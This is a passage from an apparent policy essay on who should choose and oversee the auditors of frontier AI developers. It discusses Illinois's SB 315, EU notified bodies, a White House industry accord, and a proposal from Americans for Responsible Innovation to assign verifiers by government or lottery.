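Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It applies the audit requirement to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must have expertise in frontier AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit report must explain any failures to comply and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy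 and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency.

The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor must also get access to unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. Both rules help, but the developer still picks the auditor. A bad report could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, which gives the developer another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

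Lawyers disagree about what the auditor has to check. Levi and colleagues think the audit covers all the developer's duties under the Act, but DLA Piper (2026) thinks it covers only the section on safety frameworks, the documents that explain how developers manage catastrophic risks. If DLA Piper is right, an auditor could issue a clean report without checking whether the developer had reported its safety incidents on time.

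Generally accepted standards for this kind of audit barely exist yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that could detect deliberate deception by the developer. Readers could use a scale like this to see how much an auditor had done, since two auditors might both find "substantial compliance" after very different amounts of work. Illinois could require auditors to state the level in each report.

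Under the EU's AI Act, notifying authorities approve the outside organisations, called notified bodies, that assess AI systems. A notified body may not help to design or sell the systems it assesses, or offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. Notifying authorities may not compete with notified bodies for business, and the official who assesses a body's application may not make the final decision on it.

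Most developers of high-risk systems may check their own compliance. Outside assessment mainly applies to systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Companies normally choose the notified body that assesses them, but a public authority does the assessment when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use one of these systems.

A case under European product law shows the limits of this arrangement. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body it had hired, was certifying its quality system. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. The Gujarat auditors also arranged their visits in advance, which is one reason the surprise checks were useful.

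**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement. According to Crowell & Moring, it promises internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor and an independent committee of each company's board to receive the auditors' reports. The committee could help an auditor whom managers were trying to silence. But its members are directors of the audited company and have duties to its shareholders, so they are a poor substitute for a public overseer.

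The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they would be writing the rules that their own auditors apply. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise competition-law concerns, because private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### Who should choose the auditor

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would gradually reduce developers' control over who examines them. At first, government examiners would do all the work, because ARI thinks no healthy market in private verification exists yet. Once enough accredited verifiers were available, each developer would also hire one for each type of risk, alongside the government's examiners. Later, a verifier assigned by the government would take over most of the examiners' work, and the developer would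 still choose the other verifier.

The most useful feature is the comparison between the two verifiers' reports. Suppose the verifier chosen by the developer has a 50 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw, and the assigned one has a 20 per cent chance. If their mistakes are unrelated, both would miss it 10 per cent of the time. If the verifiers disagree, the government would investigate, and one that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

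ARI would also send all fees through a fund that the regulator controls, require verifiers to rotate, and restrict moves between verifiers and developers. It would cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer. The cap would have a large effect because there are few developers. At 25 per cent, a verifier with no other business would need at least four of them as clients. Large accounting firms, which earn most of their revenue elsewhere, could easily meet the cap, but a small specialist laboratory might not be able to.

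The plan would also need many verifiers. ARI lists five types of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control, so examining six developers twice for each risk would take 60 examinations per cycle. The plan therefore keeps a permanent team of government examiners, who would do a share of the work at every stage and could take over if the market failed to develop.

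Developers have reasonable arguments for choosing their own auditors. They know which auditors understand their systems, they have to trust the auditor with secrets that rivals or foreign spies want to steal, and they can quickly dismiss an incompetent one. Accreditation should address most of these concerns if the overseer tests auditors' skill and security before approving them. A developer could also object to a particular auditor for stated reasons, such as recent work for a competitor, but not choose the replacement.

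Assignment creates a different risk if politicians control it. A government could send a strict verifier to a company that had criticised the president and a lenient one to a company that had built a data centre in a swing state. ARI suggests that the Commerce Department might run the whole system and does not propose an independent board to oversee assignments. The plan would be safer if the statute required assignment by public lottery among accredited verifiers without conflicts of interest, similar to the lottery the Gujarat researchers used for their auditors. The commerce secretary could then influence who was accredited, but not who examined a particular company.
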